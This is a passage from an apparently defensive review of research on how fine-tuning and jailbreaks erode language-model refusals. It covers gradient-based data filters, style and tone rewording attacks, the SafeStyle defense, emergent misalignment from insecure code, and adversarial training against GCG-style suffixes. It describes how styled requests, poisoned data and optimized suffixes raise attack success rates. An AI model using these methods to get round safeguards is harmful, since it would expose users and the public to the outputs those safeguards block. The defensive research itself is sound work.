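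The filter also helped against ActorBreaker, a conversational attack that begins with innocent questions about people or things connected to the harmful request. The ASR was 2.7 to 6.0 points lower than after random removal. The gains are moderate, and the small models still failed on 30% to 41% of requests under GCG. Reddy and colleagues report no scores from before fine-tuning, so the share of the damage that the filter prevented is unknown.

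Filtering barely reduced the models' usefulness. On six tests of knowledge, instruction following, programming, mathematics and medicine, the largest fall for Llama 3.1 8B was one percentage point, from 68.5% to 67.5% on school mathematics. Some apparent improvements did not come from the filter. Qwen's instruction-following score rose from 37.2% to 46.1%, but removing data at random also raised it to 45.2%, and scores varied a lot between runs on the full data.

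Refusals of harmless requests are a bigger concern. On ORBench, which tests for them, the SafeTulu models refused 51% to 67% of requests, about as many as the models trained on all the data. But three of the four refused 2.7 to 5.5 percentage points more than their counterparts trained after random removal. Part of the safety advantage over random removal may therefore come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

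The comparison with the language-model judge is also weaker evidence than it seems. The judge rated each example from 0 (safe) to 5, and a random draw broke ties at the cutoff. This method removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven subsets, covering mathematics, code, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues take the nearly constant rate in mathematics as a sign that the judge detects only surface content. A simpler explanation is that the judge rated nearly all the examples in these subsets 0, so the random draw chose most of those removed. In that case, the judge rated only about 5% of Tulu 3 above 0, and roughly three-quarters of what was removed was a random sample.

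On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 5%, 10% and 20% of the data by gradient lowered the ASR from 38.0% to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3%, but with 40% removed it was 39.0%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a large cut starts to delete data that supports safety. There was no control that removed a random 40%, so the loss of data in general could also be responsible.

Even when the filter cut only 20% of Tulu 3, it removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, the two subsets made for safety training. One of the deleted examples was a one-sentence refusal of an illegal request. A trainer could exempt these subsets, but Reddy and colleagues did not test that.

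Attribution methods commonly misidentify refusals as harmful answers. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones and scored each method on how well it ranked the unsafe ones first, with 1 as a perfect score. Adding refusals of harmful requests lowered gradient similarity's score on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.567 to 0.442. Representation similarity's score fell from 0.989 to 0.585, while that of the content classifier Llama Guard hardly changed (0.782 to 0.766).

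### Gradients or representations

SimpleLoRIF beat the older gradient score, but Reddy and colleagues did not compare it with LARF, DataShield or any other filter that uses internal representations. Other studies give mixed evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' removal tests, LARF and DataShield both left lower ASRs on DirectHarm4 than two older gradient methods. *Concept Influence* reports that gradients were more reliable when the subject of the training data was far from the bad behavior. In its tests, simple filters based on internal representations were about 20 times faster and did well when the subject was close to the behavior, but they sometimes failed entirely on mathematics data with deliberate mistakes.

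On OpenAssistant, a real collection of human conversations, the fastest of those simple filters did best. A model trained on the 5% of examples that this filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole collection, and its score for harmful behavior was 0.8 instead of about 2.3 on a 100-point scale. But about 2% to 3% of the collection is toxic, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter works on purely harmless data.

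A better detector is not always a better filter. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, the classifier WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. A gradient method had an AUC of 0.917 but filtered at least as well. Only removing data and retraining can show which approach is better for Tulu 3.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Gradients are useful mainly because two examples with unrelated content can push the weights the same way. For single tokens, the similarity of two gradients in a layer is (δ · δ′)(x · x′), which is high when the layer receives similar inputs (x and x′) and training corrects its output in similar ways (δ and δ′). For example, a content filter would classify a numbered list of vitamin tips and numbered instructions for a crime as unrelated, but training on either makes the model more likely to open with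 a list item, so their gradients may be close. In principle, gradients can therefore expose a harmless feature that makes the model less likely to refuse.

Reddy and colleagues looked for such a link in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They used 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, 6,000 matched examples of secure code, and two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the insecure set. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming, kept the clearly harmful answers, and scored every code example by its average gradient similarity to those answers.

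The insecure code scored higher than the secure code more often than chance, with an AUC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. The Mistral result is impressive, given that the code and the harmful answers share no subject. But insecure code is flawed in itself, so these results aren't direct evidence about harmless features.

The signal also appeared only after the insecure-code training. With the same models before that training, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so a filter run beforehand would have had almost no signal to use. The method may be more useful for investigating a model that has already gone wrong. However, SafeTulu got results with gradients from an ordinary model, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general loss of safety leaves a signal that transfers more easily.

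### False alarms among a million examples

Half of the code examples in that test were insecure. In a real dataset, risky examples may be rare, and then even an AUC of 0.865 means that nearly all flagged examples are harmless. If p is the share of risky examples, t the share of those that the filter flags, and f the share of harmless examples that it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged examples that are really risky is:

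pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

As an illustration, assume a dataset of one million examples, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are risky. Assume also that the scores of risky and harmless examples follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the AUC is 0.865. The trainer can then choose among cutoffs such as these:

| False-alarm rate | Risky examples found | Harmless examples flagged | Flagged examples that are risky |
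|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 764 | 199,800 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 466 | 49,950 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 222 | 9,990 | 2.2% |

The 5% cutoff would make 90% of the flags correct if risky and harmless examples were equally common, but fewer than 1% correct when only 0.1% of examples are risky. With an AUC of 0.604, the 20% cutoff would find only about 320 of the 1,000 risky examples.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the trainer does with the flagged examples. Deleting 200,000 harmless examples may do little harm, as the results on Tulu 3 suggest, but nobody could review that many by hand, and a provider that rejected customers' data because it was flagged would nearly always be wrong. The 236 risky examples that the 20% cutoff misses could be the more serious problem. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as datasets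 grow, so a filter that misses a fixed share of them offers less protection on a larger dataset.

An AUC averages over all cutoffs, though, and a filter for a large dataset can do much better than the illustration if its ranking is very accurate at the top. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a method called DABUF, tested on data where unsafe examples really are rare. The researchers hid 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, among nearly 42,000 others, so only 0.23% of the data was unsafe. They also ranked the training examples by gradient similarity, but to a small reference set from the training data itself, because a model's long harmful outputs consist largely of ordinary words, which dilute the signal. To build the reference set, a classifier proposed fewer than 200 candidates,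 and people confirmed which were unsafe.

Of the 100 examples that DABUF ranked highest using Llama-3-8B, 51 were unsafe. A random selection would usually have contained none. Removing those 100 examples and retraining lowered the ASR from 93.3% to 86.7%, whereas a model trained only on the ordinary harmless data had an ASR of 66.7%. In a second test, with fewer unsafe examples, taken from XSTest-Response, the ASR fell from 50% to 5%. Llama Guard found as many of those unsafe examples, but removing its selections left the ASR at 50%. The two test sets had only 30 and 20 requests, so the percentages are rough.

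DABUF had an easier task than SimpleLoRIF in one important way, because its targets contained openly harmful answers of the same kind as its reference. Rare, harmless-looking examples that weaken refusal are harder to find.

### Failed tool calls and direct answers

Reddy and colleagues compared the words in deleted and retained examples within each subset of Tulu 3 to learn what SimpleLoRIF had removed. In NuminaMath, where a model solves problems by writing and running Python, the filter deleted examples with error messages at 1.71 times the subset's average rate. In PersonaHub, it deleted simple requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times the average rate and problems that called for calculus at 0.51 times. The filter also tended to delete word problems with plain arithmetic and keep those with explicit algebra.

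They suggest that failed tool calls and simple narrative arithmetic may weaken safety, and that direct answers in general may teach a model to comply immediately. The effects are smaller than the ratios make them sound. The filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, so a ratio of 1.71 means it removed about 13% of the examples with errors.

The pattern of direct answers isn't consistent, either. In CodeAlpaca, the filter was more likely to delete general discussions of software architecture (1.75) and slightly less likely to delete answers with runnable code (0.89), the reverse of what the theory predicts. The deleted examples were clearly shorter in only six of the 11 main subsets, so short answers don't explain the selection. In many subsets, the comparison found no recognizable pattern. Numbered lists, which earlier filters often picked out, are not among the reported patterns.

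Reddy and colleagues rightly call these findings "suggestive rather than established", since all of them are correlations with the choices of a filter that makes mistakes. To test them directly, they propose deleting only the NuminaMath examples with error messages, retraining, and seeing whether the ASR falls. Until someone does this, failed tool calls are only a plausible cause.

### What a score for each example leaves out

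The results depend on the unsafe reference, and Reddy and colleagues tested only SafeRLHF for filtering Tulu 3. In their code experiment, the fine-tuned Qwen model's AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247 when the reference was harmful answers from the Mistral model. The secure code then usually looked more dangerous. The reverse exchange only lowered Mistral's AUC from 0.865 to 0.832. A reference's incidental wording can also skew the results. In *Concept Influence*, a standard gradient method traced a violent answer that mentioned legal rules to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

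Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could manipulate estimated influence to hide unsafe data. Neither they nor Reddy and colleagues tested their filters against such an attack.

Training also goes far beyond the single small step that the first-order approximation assumes. SimpleLoRIF computes each gradient once, on a small model, but the models in the Tulu 3 experiment went through about 2,300 training steps. The gradients of later examples change along the way. After one step of size η on example a, the gradient of example b is approximately:

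g_b − ηH_b g_a

Here g_a and g_b are the original gradients, and the matrix H_b describes how b's gradient changes with the weights. The second term depends on both examples. If b is harmful only once a has changed the model, neither will get a high score in advance. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution scores can't reveal such interactions. Finding them would require retraining on different combinations of examples, and a million examples have far too many combinations to try.

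## Adding refusals written in the style of the training data

Filters delete examples, so a customer who wants a model that writes lists loses some of the lists in the training data. A trainer can instead keep all the styled data and add a few harmful requests that ask for the same style, each paired with a refusal. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues developed a defense of this kind, SafeStyle, in *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025, revised 2026). They argue that styled data makes a model less safe by teaching it to treat the style wording in a request as a sign that the request is harmless.

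### Requests with and without their style words

They first looked for this effect in models as released. They took harmful requests from seven public benchmarks and split each one into an intent and a style pattern, such as "create a list of". GPT-4o extracted the intent using only words already in the request, and a second model checked the result. This produced 2,134 requests, each in two versions, with and without the style words.

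In the paper's first version, 28 of 32 models complied more often with the full requests, and in the revision, 32 of 36 did. The increase was largest for Mistral's models and smallest, or even negative, for the Gemma and Llama families. It did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date.

The comparison is imperfect because the removed words often specify what the model should produce. One benchmark request is for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, but its short version is only "Exploit vulnerabilities in a software or operating system." A model that replies to the short version with general remarks will look safer, but the short version doesn't mention a script.

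In a smaller but more convincing control, Xiao and colleagues added each of six style requests to 50 hand-prepared harmful intents and tested all 36 models. The attack success rate (ASR) rose by an average of 28.7 percentage points for Shakespearean English, 13.4 for news stories, 10.2 for poems, 5.1 for legal documents, 3.5 for code and 1.5 for lists.

With 50 intents, 1.5 points is less than one extra success per model, so asking for a list in plain words hardly affects refusal. Zhao and colleagues' optimized numbered-points suffix for Llama-2, by contrast, almost eliminated refusal. The optimization selected that suffix because it made the model produce a list, whereas a model can refuse a plain request for one.

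To explain the differences between models, the researchers measured how much more attention each model gave to the style words than to the intent words before it began its answer. They ranked the models by this measure and by the increase in ASR. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.571 for the original 32 models and 0.456 for the 36 in the revision. Squaring the second figure gives 0.21, so attention accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking by ASR increase.

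This correlation does not establish the cause. Most of the models come from a few families. Mistral's models tend to be high on both measures and Google's Gemma models low on both, so any other difference between the families could produce the correlation. Style words also often come at the start of the request, and models tend to attend heavily to the first tokens whatever they are. A better test would be to reduce the attention to style words and check whether refusals return.

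The length of the style wording matters even less. Its correlation with the increase in ASR was 0.129, so length accounts for under 2% of the variation between requests.

For the OLMo family, whose instruction-tuning data is public, the style patterns that raised the ASR shared more two-word phrases with that data than the patterns that did not. This fits the idea that models learn the association in training. The researchers then tested this idea directly.

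### Fine-tuning on one style at a time

They took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, none of them about lists or poems, and made six versions of each. One kept the original wording, with its mixture of styles, and another had no style words. The other four asked for a list or a poem, either at the start of the instruction or at the end. GPT-4o answered every version. All six versions covered the same subjects, so differences between the models trained on them should come mainly from the style.

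Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five of these versions, repeating each run three times, and tested the models on the 2,134 harmful requests in all six versions. Every kind of fine-tuning raised the ASR. The list data raised it the most overall, including on requests for other styles, and the original mixture raised it the least.

The sharpest increase came when a harmful request asked for the style used in the training data. This increase became prominent after the first checkpoint, which was 40% of the way through the first pass, or only about three weight updates at 128 examples per batch. Whether the style words came at the start or the end of the instruction made little difference.

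A later experiment used 10,000 pairs for each of the six styles. The same model's ASR on harmful requests in the training style rose by 28.0 points for lists, 39.4 for poems, 34.2 for news stories, 56.7 for legal documents, 13.2 for Shakespearean English and 36.0 for code.

The result for poems seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on poems did less harm to two open models than fine-tuning on random data. The results probably differ because Zhao and colleagues tested with plain harmful requests, while these requests asked for a poem. A provider that tests a fine-tuned model only with plainly worded requests could therefore miss the damage. A poem about a crime may also be less useful to a criminal than a set of instructions, so the two success rates don't represent the same amount of harm.

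The matched increase in ASR was much smaller when half of the training instructions had their style words removed. Limiting the share of styled examples would therefore reduce the risk, but it would also reduce the improvement in the style that the customer wanted. The experiment compared only shares of 0%, 50% and 100%, so it doesn't show where to set the limit.

After training on "Create a list to ...", the model also complied more often with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The increase was considerably smaller when the requests shared only the word "Create" with the training data. Removing a stock phrase from the training data would therefore leave much of the problem, so a defense has to cover the style itself.

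### Fifty refusals among ten thousand examples

SafeStyle always adds 50 safety examples, or one for every 200 examples in a set of 10,000. They come from a collection by Bianchi and colleagues, who took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke an AI system, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write refusals.

If a dataset has a single style, SafeStyle rewrites the safety examples to match it. For instance, it rewrites a harmful instruction to begin with "Create a list to ..." and keeps a refusal as the answer. If a dataset has many styles, SafeStyle uses GPT-4o to extract the style wording from the data. It then samples ten two-word phrases, favoring common ones, and GPT-4o includes at least one of them in each safety example.

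Xiao and colleagues chose 50 refusals after trying different numbers of them in the list data. Adding more lowered the ASR further but also made the model worse at writing lists.

They compared SafeStyle with five other defenses. The simplest adds the safety examples in their original wording, and a variant paraphrases them to resemble the customer's data. A third uses Qi and colleagues' penalty on changes to the first tokens. A fourth freezes the layers that seem most important for safety, and a fifth adds a safety instruction to the prompt only when the model is in use.

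The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first six numeric columns show the change in ASR, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the training style. The last column shows the gain in style quality, averaged over the six styles. Style quality is a length-corrected win rate that measures how often GPT-4o prefers the model's answer to a reference answer in the same style.

| Defense | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code | Gain in style quality |
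|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 | 9.4 |
| Original refusals | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 | −6.9 | −1.7 | 9.4 |
| Paraphrased refusals | −2.2 | +22.4 | +7.3 | +8.6 | −4.9 | −2.4 | 9.1 |
| First-token penalty | +0.5 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −6.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 6.6 |
| Frozen layers | +15.5 | +25.3 | +26.2 | +31.8 | −13.6 | +24.9 | 7.2 |
| Safety instruction | +2.0 | +11.2 | +17.2 | +31.0 | −26.8 | −4.0 | 6.3 |
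| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 | −34.0 | −8.4 | 8.9 |

With SafeStyle, the ASR ended lower than it started in every style. The original refusals worked nearly as well for lists, but the ASR still rose a lot for poems.

The first-token penalty also kept the ASR close to its starting level, so SafeStyle's main advantage over it on this model is in style quality, where the penalty lost almost a third of the gain. The penalty was also less reliable elsewhere. On Gemma 3 12B, the ASR for Shakespearean requests rose 26.7 points with the penalty and 16.0 points with no defense.

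The 34-point drop for Shakespearean English is a special case because the original model already complied with many harmful requests in that style. The added refusals fixed a weakness that fine-tuning had not caused.

Results on the other two models were similar. These figures are averages over the six styles.

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, original refusals | ASR, SafeStyle | Style gain, no defense | Style gain, SafeStyle |
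|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +28.6 | +11.6 | −11.6 | 12.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +34.6 | +3.2 | −10.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +16.7 | +4.9 | −6.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

SafeStyle had the lowest ASR in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and style. The exception was Gemma with code, where the safety instruction gave an ASR one point lower. On Llama, results from two other judge models were consistent with those from GPT-4o. SafeStyle also offset the smaller ASR increases in a version of Llama trained to reason step by step.

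The single-style test favors SafeStyle, though, because SafeStyle's added refusals and the harmful test requests get their style from the same kind of opening phrase, such as "Create a list to ...". The harmful subjects come from different collections, so the model hasn't simply memorized the answers, but it has practiced refusing requests worded very much like those in the test.

### Why the style has to match

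A simplified model shows why refusals in the wrong style can fail. Let s be 1 if a request asks for the style and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the log-odds that the model answers are:

a + b·s − c·h

Here a is the general tendency to answer, b is the effect of the style, and c is the effect of harm. If a = 2, b = 0 and c = 6, a harmful request for a list has log-odds of −4, or a 2% chance of an answer. If fine-tuning on harmless lists then raises b to 5, the log-odds rise to 1, or a 73% chance.

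Adding plainly worded refusals doesn't correct this. Plain harmful requests still have log-odds of −4, so the model already refuses them and training on them changes very little. The model now tends to answer harmful requests for lists, so training it to refuse them must lower b, raise c or lower a. Harmless list requests in the same data limit how far a and b can fall, because the model still has to answer them. This leaves the harmfulness of the request as the best guide to when to refuse.

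This may also be why 50 examples are enough. Training changes the weights most on examples the model gets badly wrong, which at first include these matched refusals.

Real fine-tuning probably also raises *a*, making the model more likely to answer any request. Refusals in any style counteract that, which would explain why the original ones helped so much in most cases. The formula is only an illustration, since a language model doesn't have separate parameters for style and harm.

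### Matching matters less on mixed data

If this account is right, matching the style should matter less when the training data has many styles, because no single style becomes strongly tied to compliance. Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models on Dolly, which has about 15,000 examples, and on all of Alpaca, with new answers from GPT-4o. They tested these models on the harmful requests in their original wording. The ASR columns again show changes in percentage points.

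| Model and dataset | ASR, no defense | ASR, original refusals | ASR, SafeStyle | Quality gain, no defense | Quality gain, SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | +29.5 | −1.0 | −1.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Alpaca | +17.8 | +4.0 | −1.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | +4.8 | −0.8 | −4.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Dolly | +33.8 | −5.2 | −5.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
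| Gemma 3 12B, Alpaca | −0.3 | −4.5 | −5.7 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

On Dolly, the original refusals prevented all of the damage, and matching their style to the data improved the result by less than one point. On Alpaca, matching improved it by 1.2 to 5.8 points. For an ordinary mixed dataset, most of the benefit therefore comes from including refusals, whatever their style.

This is a much better result than filtering achieved. Even after DataShield's filtering, fine-tuning on Dolly raised the same Llama model's ASR by 36 points. There is no direct comparison, because the test requests, judges and training settings differed and none of the five rival defenses was a filter. Still, the difference is large, and adding 50 refusals takes far less work than ranking thousands of examples.

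The defense's effect on harmless requests is less certain. The quality scores, which would fall if the model began refusing ordinary instructions, mostly held up. But the researchers used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that also contains safe prompts designed to expose needless refusals. They don't report how often the defended models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, or harmless requests in the matched style that touch on a sensitive subject.

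### Styles missing from the added refusals

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on poems or lists and varied the style of the added refusals. Only refusals in the training style fully preserved safety in both cases, and the difference was larger for poems than for lists. Trainers can match only the styles they recognize, so if they overlook a damaging style in a dataset, the added refusals will probably protect against it only in part.

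A request can also use a style that appears in neither the training data nor the refusals. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on news stories or legal documents and averaged the change in ASR over requests in all six styles. With SafeStyle, ASR fell by an average of 1.6 points after training on news stories and 1.5 points after training on legal documents. With no defense, it rose by an average of 1.6 and 56.3 points, respectively. They conclude that SafeStyle is robust to unseen styles.

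The evidence for that is weak. The original refusals lowered the same averages by 1.0 and 0.9 points, so matching the style added little. Each average also includes the style the model was trained on. In the main experiment, SafeStyle lowered the ASR for news requests by 8.2 points. If that figure applies here, news accounts for most of the overall fall, and the ASR for the other five styles fell by only 0.3 points on average. The same calculation for the original refusals gives a fall of 2.1 points, which would make them better than SafeStyle on unseen styles.

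However, the calculation also implies that the other five styles became 4.9 points safer without any defense. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which fine-tuning raised the ASR for every style of request. The two sets of figures may therefore not be comparable. Separate results for each unseen style would settle the question.

There are many styles that the added refusals could miss. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested 16 models on harmful requests rewritten in eleven tones, such as fearful, curious, flattering and threatening. On 200 requests from HarmBench, the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 2.5% to 19.5% when GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, and against Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct it rose from 10.5% to 63.0%.

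Those increases overstate the effect of any one tone. Averaged over the models, the original HarmBench requests succeeded 10.4% of the time. Requests in the most effective tone, curiosity, succeeded 13.8% of the time, and those in hostile tones less than 5%. The much higher headline rates apparently come from counting a request as successful if any of its eleven versions works. This is still a problem for defenders, because an attacker can try all eleven.

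Tone is also harder to match than format, since a fearful request may contain no phrase such as "create a list". Panda and Rai use a second model to rewrite each prompt in neutral language before the main model reads it, and leave the training data unchanged. This reduced the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench from 19.5% to 5.5%.

SafeStyle would also need changes to work on datasets like those of Zhao and colleagues, which paired ordinary prompts with uniformly styled answers. It looks for style wording in the instructions, which may not contain any in such data. A natural extension would be to write the refusals as numbered points, so that opening an answer with "1." no longer implies compliance. Xiao and colleagues did not test this, nor did they test SafeStyle against optimized suffixes. A suffix can force a style that the request never mentions, so success against plain-English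 requests is weak evidence that SafeStyle protects against suffixes.

### Safety data that resembles the customer's data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* seems to recommend the opposite of SafeStyle. In it, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) report that a model's safeguards are weaker after fine-tuning if its original safety data was similar to the fine-tuning data.

They tested this by doing the safety training themselves. They trained base models to follow instructions on 52,000 conversations mixed with either 1,000 or 5,000 refusals, drawn from Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to 7,774 harmful prompts. For each later fine-tuning dataset, they chose the refusals whose internal representations were most similar to that data, the least similar ones, or a random selection.

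They then fine-tuned each model on one of four datasets: Alpaca, the Samsum dialogue summaries, 100 harmless lists, or 100 openly harmful examples. With 5,000 refusals, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca gave harmful answers to 44.67% of test requests if the refusals were similar to Alpaca and 39.67% if they were dissimilar. For Samsum, the rates were 39.00% and 35.67%.

Without any further defense, the models with similar refusals gave more harmful answers in 31 of the 32 comparisons across four models, by an average of six points. The direction is very consistent, although differences of this size could easily be noise in a single comparison.

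The explanation is less clear, because most of this gap existed before the customer's fine-tuning began. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models with similar refusals gave harmful answers. All figures are averaged over the two amounts of safety data, and those from after fine-tuning are also averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
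|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Hsiung and colleagues describe the initial safeguards as equally safe, which is true only of Llama-2-7B. On average, the gap between the two selections of refusals grew by only 1.6 points during fine-tuning, and on Gemma-2-9B it shrank. Refusals chosen for their similarity to one task may cover a narrower range of harmful requests, which would make a model less safe from the start. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the task. With all 7,774 refusals, Llama-2-7B's rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.33%, lower than with either selection of 5,000.

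Even if the similarity effect is real, it doesn't conflict with SafeStyle. Hsiung and colleagues varied the refusals that a model learns before the customer's fine-tuning, and nothing reinforces those refusals afterwards. SafeStyle mixes its refusals into the fine-tuning data, so they counteract the new association between style and compliance as it forms.

The two studies also match refusals to the customer's data differently. SafeStyle adds the style wording of that data to harmful requests. Hsiung and colleagues compared the model's internal state at the end of each answer, and every refusal in their pool was an ordinary Llama-2-style refusal. The refusals most similar to a set of lists were not responses to requests for lists, so they would not have taught the model to refuse in that style.

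Their own tests of added refusals fit well with SafeStyle. After safety training on the full pool, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B again and mixed in some of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, without matching the style of those examples to the training data.

| Fine-tuning data | Share of refusals relative to the dataset | Harmful answers without added refusals | Harmful answers with added refusals |
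|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum summaries | 3% | 29.67% | 2.67% |
| Alpaca | 3% | 32.33% | 21.67% |
| 100 harmless lists | 10% | 69.67% | 60.67% |

Refusals not written in the style of the training data helped least on the dataset with a single style, where matching should help most. But ten percent of its hundred examples is only ten refusals, so the small number may explain this as much as the style mismatch does.

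A provider could also combine the two approaches. With 5,000 refusals in the earlier safety training and more mixed into Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers was 17.33% when the earlier refusals were dissimilar to Alpaca and 27.67% when they were similar. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that providers keep several safety-trained models and fine-tune the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's data. Providers would have to maintain all of these models, whereas SafeStyle needs only 50 extra examples in each customer's dataset.

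## Adversarial training on optimized suffixes

SafeStyle protects a model while a customer fine-tunes it. Against suffixes added to a prompt, the developer can use adversarial training before release.

### A search inside the training loop

The training problem has two levels. Let x be a harmful request, s a suffix and θ the model's weights. Let L(θ; x + s) be the loss on a refusal, which is high when the model is unlikely to refuse the request with the suffix attached. The trainer looks for the weights that minimize

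average over x of [ max over s of L(θ; x + s) ]

The inner level searches for the suffix that most weakens the current model's refusal. The outer level changes the weights so that the model refuses despite that suffix, and then the search resumes against the changed model. In practice, the inner search usually looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, as GCG does, because that is easier to compute than overall harmfulness. *MixAT* (2025) proposes a form of adversarial training that takes less compute and applies the same two-level objective to suffixes, reworded requests and altered embedding vectors.

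For images, the inner search takes fairly little compute, because pixel values vary almost continuously and an attacker can follow the gradient. A suffix, however, consists of separate tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, and a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that matches no token. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model to see which works best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that optimizing one suffix this way against a model with seven billion parameters takes 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

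Some methods perturb embedding vectors or internal states instead of searching for tokens. *MixAT* combines such perturbations with reworded requests, and one version adds GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples. Adding the suffixes increased the time to train Zephyr-7B on one graphics processor from about two hours to 16, even though each GCG search ran for only 100 steps, compared with 500 in the test attack. With the suffixes, GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5%, or from five of 40 test requests to one.

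### Stale and refreshed suffixes

A trainer can save most of this cost by searching once, against the original model, and training on the stored suffixes. Suppose the search found the suffix s₀. Whatever the weights become later,

max over s of L(θ; x + s) ≥ L(θ; x + s₀)

because s₀ is one of the suffixes that the maximum covers. Training can reduce the right side almost to zero while the left side stays high. A low loss on stored suffixes therefore guarantees nothing about new ones. The alternative is to refresh the suffixes by searching again as the model changes, which costs more but keeps the training attacks closer to the worst case.

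Mazeika and colleagues point out that the earlier *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* used a fixed set of harmful prompts and had negative results. *MixAT* offers a more direct comparison. When all its training attacks came from the original model, the share of requests on which at least one test attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B. With only 40 requests, the first increase could be chance, but the second is probably real. But these training attacks were reworded requests with altered embeddings, so the comparison does not measure the effect of refreshing suffix strings.

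Newer methods use a second language model to update the attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together, so the attacks change along with the model they target.

Old attacks can also make a test too easy. *DACE* (2026), another method that develops attacks and defenses together, measures part of its robustness on 1,500 attack prompts that the HarmBench researchers released in 2024. Many of those prompts were optimized against particular models. A new model that refuses them shows that it resists attacks optimized against older models, which is much easier than resisting attacks optimized against itself.

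### R2D2 and its pool of attacks

To make refreshing affordable, Mazeika and colleagues developed Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which improves old suffixes instead of starting each search afresh. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases. Each has a prompt for GCG to optimize and a target t, the harmful opening that the prompt should produce. A training step has three parts:

1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
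2. Improve each of them with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the model's weights to lower the total loss.

If p is the optimized prompt, the total loss is:

−log(1 − P(t | p)) − log P(refusal | p) + loss on ordinary conversations

The first term is large when the harmful opening is likely, and the second is large when a fixed refusal sentence is unlikely. The third is the usual training loss on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, and is meant to preserve the model's general ability. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

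Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to the base version of Mistral 7B for 500 steps, which took 16 hours on eight A100 processors, or 128 GPU-hours. At 20 minutes per suffix, fresh searches for all 4,000 draws from the pool would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours. Reusing suffixes saved computation but limited the strength of the training attacks. The run included 20,000 GCG steps, an average of about 111 for each place in the pool, and every reset discarded some of that progress.

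### Strong against suffixes, weak against rewording

The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base model. Its developers trained it to be helpful but did not train it to refuse requests. Mazeika and colleagues attacked both models with 16 methods, using 400 harmful text requests. For 300 of these, a classifier counted any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success. The other 100 asked for copyrighted text, and a stricter check counted only answers that reproduced it.

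| Attack | ASR on Zephyr 7B | ASR on R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 62.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG, suffixes made on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt (suffix) | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| PEZ (suffix) | 62.5% | 2.9% |
| GBDA (suffix) | 62.8% | 0.2% |
| UAT (suffix) | 62.3% | 0.0% |
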